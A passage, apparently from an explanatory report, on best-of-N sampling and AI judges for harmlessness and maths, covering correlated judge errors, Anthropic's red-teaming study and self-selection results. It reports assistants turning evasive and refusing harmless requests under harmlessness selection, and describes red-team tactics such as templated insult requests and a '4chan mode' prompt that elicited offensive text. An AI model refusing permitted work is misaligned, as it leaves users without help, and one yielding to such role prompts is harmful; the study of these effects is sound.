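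A judge's acceptances are also much less reliable on hard prompts, where good responses are rare, because acceptance only multiplies the existing odds that a response is good. For example, a judge might accept 90% of acceptable draws and 10% of unacceptable ones. If 80% of the draws for a prompt are acceptable, 97.3% of those it accepts will be acceptable. If only 1% of the draws are acceptable, that figure falls to 8.3%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) measured this effect by grouping prompts by how many attempts a model needed before a response passed the judge. Human experts who rechecked the accepted answers found more false passes among prompts that had needed more attempts, so an answer accepted after many attempts deserves less trust.

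### Correct answers that the vote passes over

A selection method can fail to pick a correct answer even when the model has written one. Brown and colleagues collected 10,000 draws from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of 128 MATH problems. The model wrote at least one correct answer to 126 of the problems (98%), but majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, got only about 55 of the 128 right (43%).

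This happens because the model performs unevenly across problems. Only two problems had no correct answer in 10,000 draws, so at least 42 of the 44 problems that it almost never solves had one. A perfect judge would have found that answer, but a vote can't, because a correct answer that appears in 1% of draws loses to any wrong answer that appears in 5%, and more draws only make those proportions more exact. Brown and colleagues found that majority voting and selection with a reward model both levelled off at around 100 draws.

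They also checked whether the rare correct answers were lucky guesses, which no judge could be expected to recognise. They read 105 worked solutions with correct final answers to problems from GSM8K, an easier set of school word problems. The reasoning was valid in over 90% of them. Of the 15 solutions to problems that the model got right at most 10% of the time, 11 were valid, one was not, and the other three came from a problem whose official answer was wrong. Most of the rare correct answers therefore had valid reasoning that a better judge could have recognised.

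Coverage grew slowly but over a wide range. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one draw and 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57%, but none of the Pythia models solved any of the contest problems in 10,000 draws. Brown and colleagues fitted many of these curves with the formula c ≈ exp(a·k^b), where c is coverage, k is the number of draws, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task (this a is unrelated to the one in the success formula). Coverage rises gradually because the problems vary widely in difficulty, so a few more come within reach each time the number of draws multiplies. If every problem were equally hard, coverage would approach 100% much more abruptly.

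In mathematics, different solutions can end in the same number, so a majority vote over the draws can select an answer. Two harmless responses to a question about wrecking a car may have no words in common, so the choice between them depends entirely on the judge.

### Asking the judge again

If one verdict is right 52% of the time, a majority of many verdicts might do better. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote approaches certainty as the jury grows, if each juror is right more often than not and the jurors err independently. At 52% accuracy, the majority of 101 independent verdicts is right about 66% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 is right about 90% of the time. That would raise LLaMA 7B's ceiling from 66% to about 78% with 101 verdicts and about 94% with 1,001. Even 101 verdicts on each of 500 draws would take 50,500 judgements per prompt.

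All of this depends on independence, and a model that reads the same text again tends to make the same mistake again. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the errors go together, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means that every verdict repeats the first. For judges from the Qwen3 family on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97. The smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. (Independent votes would have made it worse, at about 43% with five, because a majority exaggerates whatever tendency the single votes have.)

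Yang and colleagues could predict such results with a model that gives each item its own probability of a correct verdict and treats the votes on that item as independent given that probability. On LLMBar, the model's typical error was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for the formula that assumes independence. Under this model, if a judge has 52% accuracy and its verdicts have a correlation of 0.7, the majority vote cannot exceed about 52% accuracy, however many verdicts are collected. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the limit is about 55%.

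Taking the majority of repeated verdicts makes a judge more consistent, but the majority can still be wrong. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority. The verdict never changed on about three questions in ten, but on another 28% it went against the majority more than a fifth of the time. It took an average of 11 verdicts to recover the 50-verdict majority with 95% probability. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 774 reports by AI agents eight times each. It gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of them, which left even less disagreement for repetition to resolve.

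Shared errors can also make a majority worse than a single verdict. Since the ceiling depends on t/f, Iyengar's condition is that repeated judging lowers the ceiling when it multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true acceptances. In Iyengar's example, 40% of draws are correct. The judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and always rejects the other 10%, so repeated judging doesn't change those results. Among the wrong answers, 60% have a 75% chance of being accepted on each verdict, and the rest have a 5% chance. A single verdict accepts 47% of wrong answers. A majority of very many verdicts accepts 60%, because it always accepts the wrong answers that the judge usually accepts. The ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

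If the judge instead accepts each correct answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over many judgments accepts all of them. The ceiling then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the same wrong answers get through. An increase in false acceptances therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the ceiling rises or falls.

Both things happen with real judges. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models and compared one randomly chosen verdict with the majority of nine such choices:

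| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Problems on which the ceiling fell | 61% | at most 14% |
| Average ceiling, one verdict → nine | about 72%, no change | 57% → 64% |
| Change in success with 64 draws | almost none | +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further votes mostly confirmed the mistake. On GPQA, the judges accepted wrong answers less uniformly, and the votes helped. But if each verdict took as much compute as a new draw, collecting nine verdicts per draw was a bad use of fixed compute even on GPQA.

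Using different models as judges ought to help more than asking one model repeatedly, but their errors overlap too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or leaves open another. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with about 94% if the models' errors had been independent. The best single model was right on 71.8%. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when chance would predict fewer than one. By a standard statistical measure, the nine votes held as much information as 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6.

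The problem extends to safety judgments. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. The three models averaged 71% accuracy individually, and their majority vote got 68%. That difference is only about nine pairs, but the vote showed no sign of the improvement that three independent judges would bring.

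A stricter rule is to return a response only if the judge accepts it in every verdict. The +1 score in Li and colleagues' test is this rule with two verdicts. If errors are independent, each further verdict multiplies the odds by t/f, so the ceiling could rise toward 100%. For LLaMA 7B, however, reaching 95% would take 30 unanimous verdicts, and a harmless draw would be accepted 30 times in a row only about once in 330 million tries.

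Shared errors also undermine this rule for better judges. Han (2026) explains why in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. The wrong answers that survive the early checks are the ones this judge is most likely to accept, so later checks catch fewer and fewer. Han works through a case in which half of the answers are correct and the judge accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones, with an error correlation of 0.3. If the errors were independent, 99.8% of the answers that pass five checks would be correct, but with this correlation only 95.3% are. If the judge always accepts some kinds of error, the share of correct answers has a limit below 100%, however many checks are added.

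This is a particular danger when a model judges its own writing. Han cites an experiment in which 14 open models missed, on average, 64.5% of the errors in their own answers but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. Han advises looking for a judge that makes different mistakes, such as a model from another family or an external tool, before adding more checks by the same judge.

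Hossain and colleagues found some support for this on the safety pairs. The majority vote of a panel of six frontier models was right on 67.3% of them. Adding five much smaller open models raised this to 71.3%, even though the new models were slightly less accurate on average. The gain was only 12 pairs out of 300, but it came from judges whose errors overlapped less with those of the original six.

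## Sixteen draws and a trained harmlessness judge

Developers can also reduce a judge's errors by training it for the task. In 2022, a year before the LLaMA experiment, Anthropic tried this with assistants that sampled 16 responses to each prompt and used a preference model to rank them by harmlessness. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had people attack these assistants and several others. The assistants with the trained judge were the hardest to provoke into harmful replies.

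### The attackers and their targets

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. In this study, 324 crowdworkers in the United States had instructions to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They chose their own topics, and most conversations lasted one to four turns. At each turn the assistant offered two responses and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end, workers rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful), without knowing which assistant they had attacked.

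There were four types of assistant, each in three sizes:

| Assistant | Where the two responses came from | Attacks at 2.7B | Attacks at 13B | Attacks at 52B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Two draws, after one example of a conversation | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | Two draws, after 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Best of 16 | The two highest-scoring of 16 draws from the prompted model | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
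| Reinforcement learning | Two draws from the prompted model after further training to please the preference model | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

The prompted model got by far the most attacks at 52B because those attacks supplied the judge's training data. At each turn of those conversations, a person compared two responses and marked one as more harmful. Ganguli and colleagues then trained models of all three sizes to predict which response people found less harmful.

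Preference models usually learn this by giving each response a score s, with the chance that people prefer response A to response B set to

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred by a person, and a two-point lead raises that chance to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made. The resulting scores are fine-grained, so 16 responses rarely tie, whereas the score in the LLaMA test had only three possible values.

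### Prompting failed and the judge helped

Workers found the prompted assistant no harder to attack than the plain one. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because the same prompt had reduced toxic text on a fixed list of test prompts. They suspected such lists are less adversarial than people in conversation.

Adding the judge to the prompted assistant made it the hardest target at every model size. The same model produced the draws with or without the judge. Picking two of the 16 at random would have been the same as drawing only two, so the improvement must have come from the judge's choices.

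The size of the improvement is harder to state because Ganguli and colleagues chart the average ratings and describe the differences in words, but don't give the averages as numbers. Across all the assistants, workers reported success in about 35% of attacks. With over 1,200 attacks on each best-of-16 assistant, chance would typically move such a percentage by only one or two points if the attacks were independent. The attacks weren't fully independent, since about 50 people made 80% of them, but the main results held up after adjusting for differences between workers and for how harmful each attack was meant to be.

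People also disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers read 500 attacks on the 52B prompted assistant and 500 on the one with reinforcement learning. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers was 0.32 for the five-point rating and 0.49 for a yes-or-no judgement. This disagreement makes the comparison less precise, but it shouldn't favour one assistant, because the attackers didn't know which one they were attacking.

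The study's second measure, the preference model's score for the worst response in each conversation, is much weaker evidence for best-of-16 because the same model had picked the responses. Even if its scores were random numbers, the top two of 16 would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the assistant would look safer without being safer. The 52B assistant trained with reinforcement learning did as well as best-of-16 on this measure, but this is little evidence about real harm because both methods optimize for that model's score.

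Neither method eliminated harmful responses. In one conversation that Ganguli and colleagues reproduce, the best-of-16 assistant first went along with a harmful request and began to object only as the conversation got worse.

### Why sixteen could be enough

Sixteen draws cover even less of the space of possible texts than the 500 that left LLaMA 7B no safer. If the size of that space were the general obstacle, 16 draws should have been hopeless. But the assistant needed only two harmless draws to get through a turn safely, one for each of the responses that the worker saw:

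| Share of draws that are harmless | Both harmless, two draws and no judge | Both harmless, 16 draws and a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 25% | 99.97% |
| 20% | 4% | 86% |
| 10% | 1% | 49% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% |

A good judge choosing from 16 draws can therefore help a lot even if four out of five responses are harmful, but hardly at all if 99 out of 100 are. The improvement in the study suggests that the prompted models' draws often included a harmless response, even when a person was trying to get harmful ones.

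In the smallest assistant, the model that wrote responses and the model that judged them had 2.7 billion parameters each, less than half as many as LLaMA 7B, whose judgments agreed with GPT-4's only 52% of the time. So a small model can be a useful judge of harm if it is trained on enough examples.

This still doesn't prove that LLaMA 7B had harmless responses to choose from. Anthropic's models had 14 examples of good conduct in their prompt, which may have led them to produce more harmless responses even though it didn't make attacks fail. The people, the requests and the measure of harm also differed. Ganguli and colleagues tried only 16 draws, so we don't know whether four would have been enough or 500 would have helped more.

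The judge also had an advantage it wouldn't have against new attackers, because many of the people who tested it had probably helped to train it. Its training attacks came from the same pool of crowdworkers, a few dozen of whom did most of the work. Some reused templates, such as asking for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describes red-team data as a way to "harden" models against different types of attack. How well this carries over to new types is less clear. When Anthropic's staff asked the assistant trained with reinforcement learning against the same judge to enter "4chan mode", it produced offensive text. The crowdworkers' data contained no attacks of this kind.

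Repeating the test with the recorded attacks wouldn't answer that question, since a recording can't adapt to the assistant's replies. The attacks are also easy for current models. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a page from a Stanford lab, lists them as a 995-item benchmark and marks it as saturated.

### Evasive answers

Ganguli and colleagues noticed that the best-of-16 assistants tended to be harmless by being evasive. An evasive reply is nearly always a safe pick for a harmlessness judge, and more draws make it more likely that there will be one to pick. Suppose a model gives an evasive reply 5% of the time, and the judge always ranks such replies first. The best of 16 draws will then be evasive 56% of the time, and the best of 100 draws 99% of the time. If this also happens with harmless requests, an assistant that rarely refused them will refuse most of them.

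Ganguli and colleagues knew that a model can be harmless simply by refusing to help, so they also trained the preference model on comparisons of helpfulness. The evasive replies suggest that this wasn't enough, though Ganguli and colleagues report only an impression of evasiveness and no count. The study also couldn't show how much evasiveness would hurt ordinary users, because every worker was trying to elicit harm and an evasive reply counted as a failed attack.

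Part of the reason may be how Anthropic collected the comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that workers picked the more helpful response when they wanted help but the more harmful one when they were attacking the model, so the attack conversations became more harmful as they went on. This explored bad behaviour thoroughly, but the paper calls it "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". A judge trained on such data can learn that a refusal is better than bomb-making instructions, but it gets much less practice at telling a curt refusal from a careful answer that helps with the harmless part of a question.

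*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited HH, the Anthropic dataset that supplied the LLaMA prompts, and found conceptual and quality failures that can make models' safety behaviour differ between demographic groups. A judge trained on such comparisons could apply the same bias every time it chooses a response.

Safety training commonly makes models refuse too much. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that existing methods often make models less helpful on harmless prompts, and that letting a model reason about a request before answering has only partly solved this.

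### A model trained to judge its own text

Anthropic's judge was a separate model, which leaves open whether a model can choose well among its own draws. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* tested this with a Llama model of 1.4 billion parameters, a fifth of the size of LLaMA 7B. Its training worked as follows:

1. The researchers first trained an outside judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to recognise unsafe text. It started close to chance and scored above 90% by the end.
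2. The small model wrote up to 16 continuations of a passage, and the outside judge scored each one several times for safety and for quality.
3. From these, the researchers took a better and a worse continuation and trained the small model to make the first more likely and the second less likely.
4. They also trained it to write the judge's reasoning and verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each of the two continuations.

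The fourth step used only pairs in which one continuation was safe and the other unsafe. Without this rule, the small model's continuations became so safe that nearly all its training examples had the verdict "safe". It then called at least 90% of a test set safe, although half was unsafe. With the rule, its verdicts were right about 86% of the time.

To choose a response, the trained model wrote eight continuations, judged each of them eight times and returned the one with the best average. That takes 64 verdicts for a single response. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, then rated whether the response was safe. The table gives the share of safe responses over five benchmarks, and separately for the unsafe prompts of XSTest, the hardest of the five:

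| Model and test | Average of 8 draws | Its own pick | Outside judge's pick | GPT-OSS-120B's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, all five | 79.2% | not tested | 90.2% | 94.3% |
| Trained model, all five | 95.6% | 98.2% | 97.0% | 99.4% |
| Original model, XSTest unsafe | 43.6% | not tested | 81.0% | 92.0% |
| Trained model, XSTest unsafe | 65.2% | 88.5% | 76.5% | 97.0% |

The trained model's picks included about three fifths fewer unsafe responses than an average random draw. (The starting figure of 94.6% given earlier came from greedy decoding.) On the unsafe XSTest prompts, the model even chose better than the outside judge used to train it.

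The training changed both how the model wrote and how it judged, so these figures alone don't show that learning to judge was necessary. Another comparison comes closer. The researchers trained one version with the usual steps and another without the fourth, using four continuations per passage. On the unsafe XSTest prompts, the two wrote about equally safe text:

| Training | Average of 8 draws | Its own pick | GPT-OSS-120B's pick |
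|---|---|---|---|
| Without learning to judge | 52.0% | 47.5% | 94.5% |
| With learning to judge | 50.0% | 73.5% | 93.5% |

Both versions had a safe continuation among their eight draws for over 90% of the prompts. Only the version trained to judge reliably picked one, while the other did no better than random selection, much like LLaMA 7B.

However, the small model may have failed without training for a simpler reason than LLaMA did. At the start of training it didn't write readable verdicts, so without training it may have had no basis for choosing. LLaMA, by contrast, had two fixed options, A and B. Not every kind of training worked, either. One variant, which used a self-play method to teach judging, picked safe continuations 46.5% of the time, while its average draw was safe 50.3% of the time.

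The original model had no safety training and no examples of good conduct in its prompt, and 79.2% of its draws were safe, close to LLaMA-2 7B's 81.2%. Using the outside judge to choose among eight draws raised that share by 11 points, while LLaMA-2 7B gained half a point by choosing among 500 draws itself.

GPT-OSS-120B's picks also give a rough estimate of a figure that Li and colleagues left out, the share of safe picks a near-perfect judge would reach. For the original model, it was 94.3%. An average draw fell 20.8 points short of complete safety, and at most 5.7 of those points were due to having no safe continuation among the eight. A better judge could have gained the other 15.1, and the outside judge gained 11 of them.

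The measurement isn't perfect. On one benchmark, the outside judge's picks scored 89.0% and GPT-OSS-120B's own picks scored 86.8%, which shouldn't happen if GPT-OSS-120B always rated the same text the same way. The tests were also milder than an attack by a person, because the tested model mostly continued passages of text, in pieces of about 128 tokens, and nobody adapted the prompts to its weaknesses. But the results make it hard to argue that an untrained model's safe responses are generally too rare for random sampling to find.

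Selection didn't seem to make the text worse. GPT-OSS-120B preferred the trained model's continuations of ordinary passages to the original model's 71.3% of the time without selection and 77.9% with it. For unsafe passages, the figure rose from 73.8% to 81.9%. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The share of safe responses to these rose from 94.5% to 97.6%, but needless refusals would have counted as safe, so this figure doesn't show whether the model refused more of them.

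### How much harmlessness to ask for

A judge that scores only harmlessness has no reason to prefer a useful answer to a refusal. One remedy is to train two judges, a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm, and combine their scores. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, pick the draw with the highest value of

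r − λc

where r is the reward, c is the cost, and λ sets how heavily harm counts. Suppose a useful but slightly risky answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.6, the useful answer wins by 1.8 to 1.6. With λ at 2, the refusal wins by 3 to −1.

Developers often set such a weight by hand. Chittepu and colleagues instead set a limit on the average cost. They take a small set of prompts, draw several responses to each, and search for the λ at which the expected cost just meets that limit. The search is easy because a higher λ never raises the expected cost. The limit applies only to the average, so an individual response can still be very harmful.

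They tested this on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The method set λ, the weight on the harm penalty, to 0.6. Without the penalty, best-of-N returned highly harmful responses. Raising λ to 2 made the responses much less helpful and only slightly safer. At 0.6, best-of-N was more helpful than SafeDPO, which trains the model that writes the responses, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which also trains that model but uses separate scores for help and harm, had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

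Those results come from evaluators built by the project behind BeaverTails, the dataset Chittepu and colleagues used to train their own judges. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses, changing λ barely affected its helpfulness or harmlessness ratings. Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini was mostly rating general quality, because its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the first evaluators. That's plausible, but the judges and the first evaluators may also apply the same standard of harm, one that others don't use. Human ratings would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

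In other recent experiments with trained judges, the results depended heavily on the models used. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports over 90% safe responses when a reward model and a cost model were used to choose among ten draws, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. But the model that generated the responses had also been trained for safety, so the improvement can't be credited to selection alone. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) applied a safety filter and then ranked the responses that passed with a reward model. Going from 1 to 256 draws raised the share of unsafe picks from 9.1% to 13.4% with one reward model and lowered it to 6.8% with another, although the draws and the filter were the same.

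## Models choosing among their own mathematics answers

Mathematics problems make it easier to tell whether a model fails to produce good responses or fails to pick them, because a program can compare every final answer with the official one. They also allow a majority vote over the sampled answers, which needs no judge.

### Judging against counting

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared the two ways of choosing. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, wrote eight solutions to each of 300 problems, 150 from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. For each problem, the model then read its own eight solutions in a single prompt with the question "Which solution is most likely correct?" and replied with a number. Mirzaei also counted the final answers of the same eight solutions, so any difference in accuracy comes from the method of choosing.

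| Model and test | One draw | Own pick from 8 | Most common of the same 8 | Own pick minus most common, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1% | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 (−13.3 to −3.3) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1% | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 (−17.3 to −6.0) |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4% | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 (−10.7 to −0.7) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 (−24.0 to −11.3) |
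| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 (−5.3 to +0.7) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 (−4.7 to +2.0) |

Counting did better in every row. For the two smaller models, its lead of 5.3 to 17.3 points is too large to attribute to chance. For the 7B model, the lead is 2.0 points or less and both intervals include zero, so the two methods may be equally good.

Self-selection looks even worse against the first column, which comes from a separate set of 16 draws per question. Choosing from eight draws never gained a model more than 3.4 points over a single draw, and the 3B model did slightly worse than a single draw on both tests. This resembles LLaMA 7B's result with 500 draws, but a shortage of good responses can't explain it here. A vote can only return an answer that the model wrote, so the 1.5B model must have had a correct solution among its eight for at least 79.3% of the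 GSM8K problems, yet it picked a correct one for only 71.3%.

The smallest model picked the first of the eight solutions about three-quarters of the time, while an unbiased judge would pick it about one time in eight. The solutions were in no particular order, so always picking the first is the same as sampling only one. The model did no better when it judged one answer at a time. In a separate test, Mirzaei asked it whether the answer it had just given was correct, and it answered yes for all 300 questions. About a quarter of its GSM8K answers and more than half of its MATH-500 answers were wrong.

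The 7B model caught up with the majority vote in accuracy mostly by choosing the same answers. Its pick differed from the most common answer on 8 GSM8K problems, compared with 30 for the 1.5B model, and on 24 MATH-500 problems, compared with 55. Mirzaei's percentages work out to 90 cases over all six rows in which the pick and the vote differed and one of them was right. The pick was right in 11 of those. The 7B model accounted for 11 of the 90 cases and was right in 3, but 11 cases are too few to predict what a larger model would do.

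The 7B results call for some caution. Mirzaei capped each solution at 1,024 tokens, which cut off some of the longer ones before they reached an answer. On the 109 MATH-500 problems where every method produced a readable answer, the 7B model's own pick beat a vote using the same compute by 2.7 points. Those problems are the shorter and easier ones, so neither this figure nor the overall one is clearly the right one. Mirzaei also tried only one judging prompt, and a prompt that scored each solution separately might have worked better.

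Counting still fails when a model gives a wrong answer more often than the correct one, as Brown and colleagues' MATH results showed. Only a judge can find a correct answer that the model rarely gives. More draws make this weakness worse. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem in 60% of draws and the same wrong answer in the other 40%. A vote is then right 73% of the time with nine draws and about 98% with 101. If the shares are reversed, the vote is right 27% of the time with nine draws and about 2% with 101.

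### How much a model's judgement adds

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, devised a measure of how useful a judge is, which they call the *generation-verification gap*. When a judge filters draws, the measure is

gap = accuracy of the draws the judge keeps − accuracy of all draws

If 32 of 128 draws are correct (25%) and the judge keeps 40 draws, 16 of them correct (40%), the gap is 15 points. A judge that filters at random has a gap of about zero, and one that prefers wrong answers has a negative gap. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the accuracy of the kept draws is the precision ceiling, so the gap is the most that extra draws can add to the accuracy of a single draw.

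A model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, however good the judge. Song and colleagues therefore also use a *relative gap*, which divides each question's gap by the share of its draws that are wrong, then averages the results over the questions. In the example, the relative gap is 15/75, or 20%. The rough ceilings calculated earlier imply relative gaps of about 5% for LLaMA 7B and 73% for LLaMA 30B.

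They measured the gap for models from seven families, including Qwen, Llama and Yi, on the test problems of GSM8K and MATH. Each model wrote 128 solutions per problem and judged each solution once. They used base models, which have had no training as assistants, and tried several ways of judging:

- The model labels a solution "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the score is the probability it gives to "Correct".
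- The model reasons about the solution first, then gives a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10.
- The model compares solutions in pairs in a knockout tournament.

Llama-2 7B had a gap of zero or less with nearly all of these methods, as did the smallest Qwen models and the older Pythia and OPT families. All of these models solved some problems, so there were correct solutions to choose. Li and colleagues also tested Llama-2 7B, which gained half a point in harmlessness from 500 draws. The mathematics result doesn't prove that it was a bad judge of harm, because a model can be bad at mathematics and still recognise an insult. But it failed to pick out its own better responses in two very different tasks, as one would expect if poor judgement was the problem.

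Asking for only a label produced no gain for some models with as many as 32 billion parameters, while asking for reasoning first always produced a gain in medium and large models. Li and colleagues asked LLaMA to choose between options A and B, which resembles asking for only a label. When models scored answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model. A judge can't rank answers that all get a 10, and LLaMA's harmlessness scores had a similar problem.

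When models scored their answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model. Song and colleagues conjecture that within a model family, each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same amount to the relative gap. The ordinary gap showed no such trend, since better models make fewer mistakes that could be removed. When the researchers had one model judge another's solutions, the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger solution writer, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

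They found much less position bias than Mirzaei did. In the tournaments, models preferred the first of two solutions 56% of the time on average. Comparing two solutions is a smaller task than choosing from eight in one long prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

Models can struggle to check answers even when the check is simple in principle. Song and colleagues gave models 288 sudoku puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid. Checking a finished grid only requires confirming that no number repeats in a row, column or block, but only the largest models, with 70 billion parameters or more, gained from judging their own solutions. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 points from filtering, while Qwen-2 7B gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen many examples of checked mathematics during training but hardly any of checked sudoku.

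### Two hundred draws from Gemini

Self-selection with hundreds of draws can work well if the model is a good enough judge. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, showed this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024 that judged its own solutions with no extra training. Their procedure was much more thorough than the one in the LLaMA test:

1. Draw 200 solutions to a problem at a temperature of 1.5, which makes them vary a lot.
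2. Have the model check each solution up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrites the solution as a formal proof, looks for errors and gives a verdict on the final answer.
3. Score each solution by the share of checks that it passes.
4. If the leading solutions score within five percentage points of each other but have different answers, have the model compare them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and return the one that wins the most pairings.

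They tested this on one 15-problem exam from AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, as well as on MATH and two problem sets from the LiveBench benchmark. The table gives the number of problems solved. The last row counts the problems with at least one correct answer among the 200 sampled, which is the score a perfect judge would have achieved.

| How the answer was chosen | AIME (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
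|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Most common of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Self-selection without paired comparisons | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Self-selection with paired comparisons | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| A perfect judge | 11 | 495 | 164 | 137 |

On AIME, self-selection solved eight of the 11 problems for which the model had written a correct answer, and voting solved four. Voting over 1,000 solutions solved only three. The figure of 137 for LiveBench Reasoning overstates what a good judge could do. Some of those puzzles ask for three yes-or-no answers, which have only eight possible combinations, so 200 draws will usually include the right one by luck.

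Problem 11 on the AIME paper is the clearest example of a judge finding what a vote can't. It asks how many triples of non-negative whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

a + b + c = 300

a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000

The second sum equals (a + b + c)(ab + bc + ca) − 3abc. Substituting 300 for a + b + c and dividing by 3 gives 100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000. Together with the first equation, this gives (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so at least one of the numbers must be 100. If a is 100, then b and c can add up to 200 in 201 ways. There are also 201 ways if b is 100 and 201 if c is 100, which makes 603. This counts the triple (100, 100, 100) three times instead of once, so the answer is 601.

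Of Gemini's 200 solutions, 124 gave the answer 1, perhaps because Gemini stopped after finding (100, 100, 100). Only one solution gave 601. It passed 98% of its checks, while the solutions that answered 1 passed at most 36%. The next highest score was 76%, for the answer 6, which 11 solutions gave. Self-selection therefore returned 601, although the vote returned 1.

The set included that solution partly by luck. If the true chance of a correct draw was one in 200, about 37% of sets of 200 draws would contain no correct solution for the judge to find.

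The same goes for the rest of the table, because Zhao and colleagues ran each test only once. On AIME, self-selection leads voting by four problems. Even if it solved four that the vote missed and lost none, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. The LiveBench Reasoning result is better evidence, because the lead of 22 problems is about 2.7 standard errors if one treats the two methods as independent. On MATH, the lead of seven is less than one standard error. Together, these results are decent evidence that a strong model can do better by judging its answers than by counting them, mainly on problems where its usual answer is wrong.

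Zhao and colleagues found that a model picked a correct solution more often when it had more sampled solutions to choose from. They looked only at problems with at least one correct sample and kept the number of checks per solution fixed. They had expected extra samples to make the choice harder, since each new wrong solution is another chance for the model to be fooled. They call this improvement *implicit scaling* and explain it by the quality of the writing. Some correct solutions skip steps or contain small slips that make a checker doubt them, and a larger set is more likely to include one without these flaws.

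Iyengar's formula for scored draws gives the same result whenever the top scores are more reliable than the middling ones. Implicit scaling therefore depends on how this judge scored these solutions, rather than being a general law about sampling. Zhao and colleagues measured it by taking smaller samples from a single set of 200 draws, leaving out problems that the vote already got right.

A full run on one AIME problem took 10,000 checks of about 13,000 tokens each, or 130 million tokens, which would have cost about $650 at the public price. Dropping weak solutions after ten checks cut that to about $200. Using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks cut it to $12.

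### What Gemini had that LLaMA lacked

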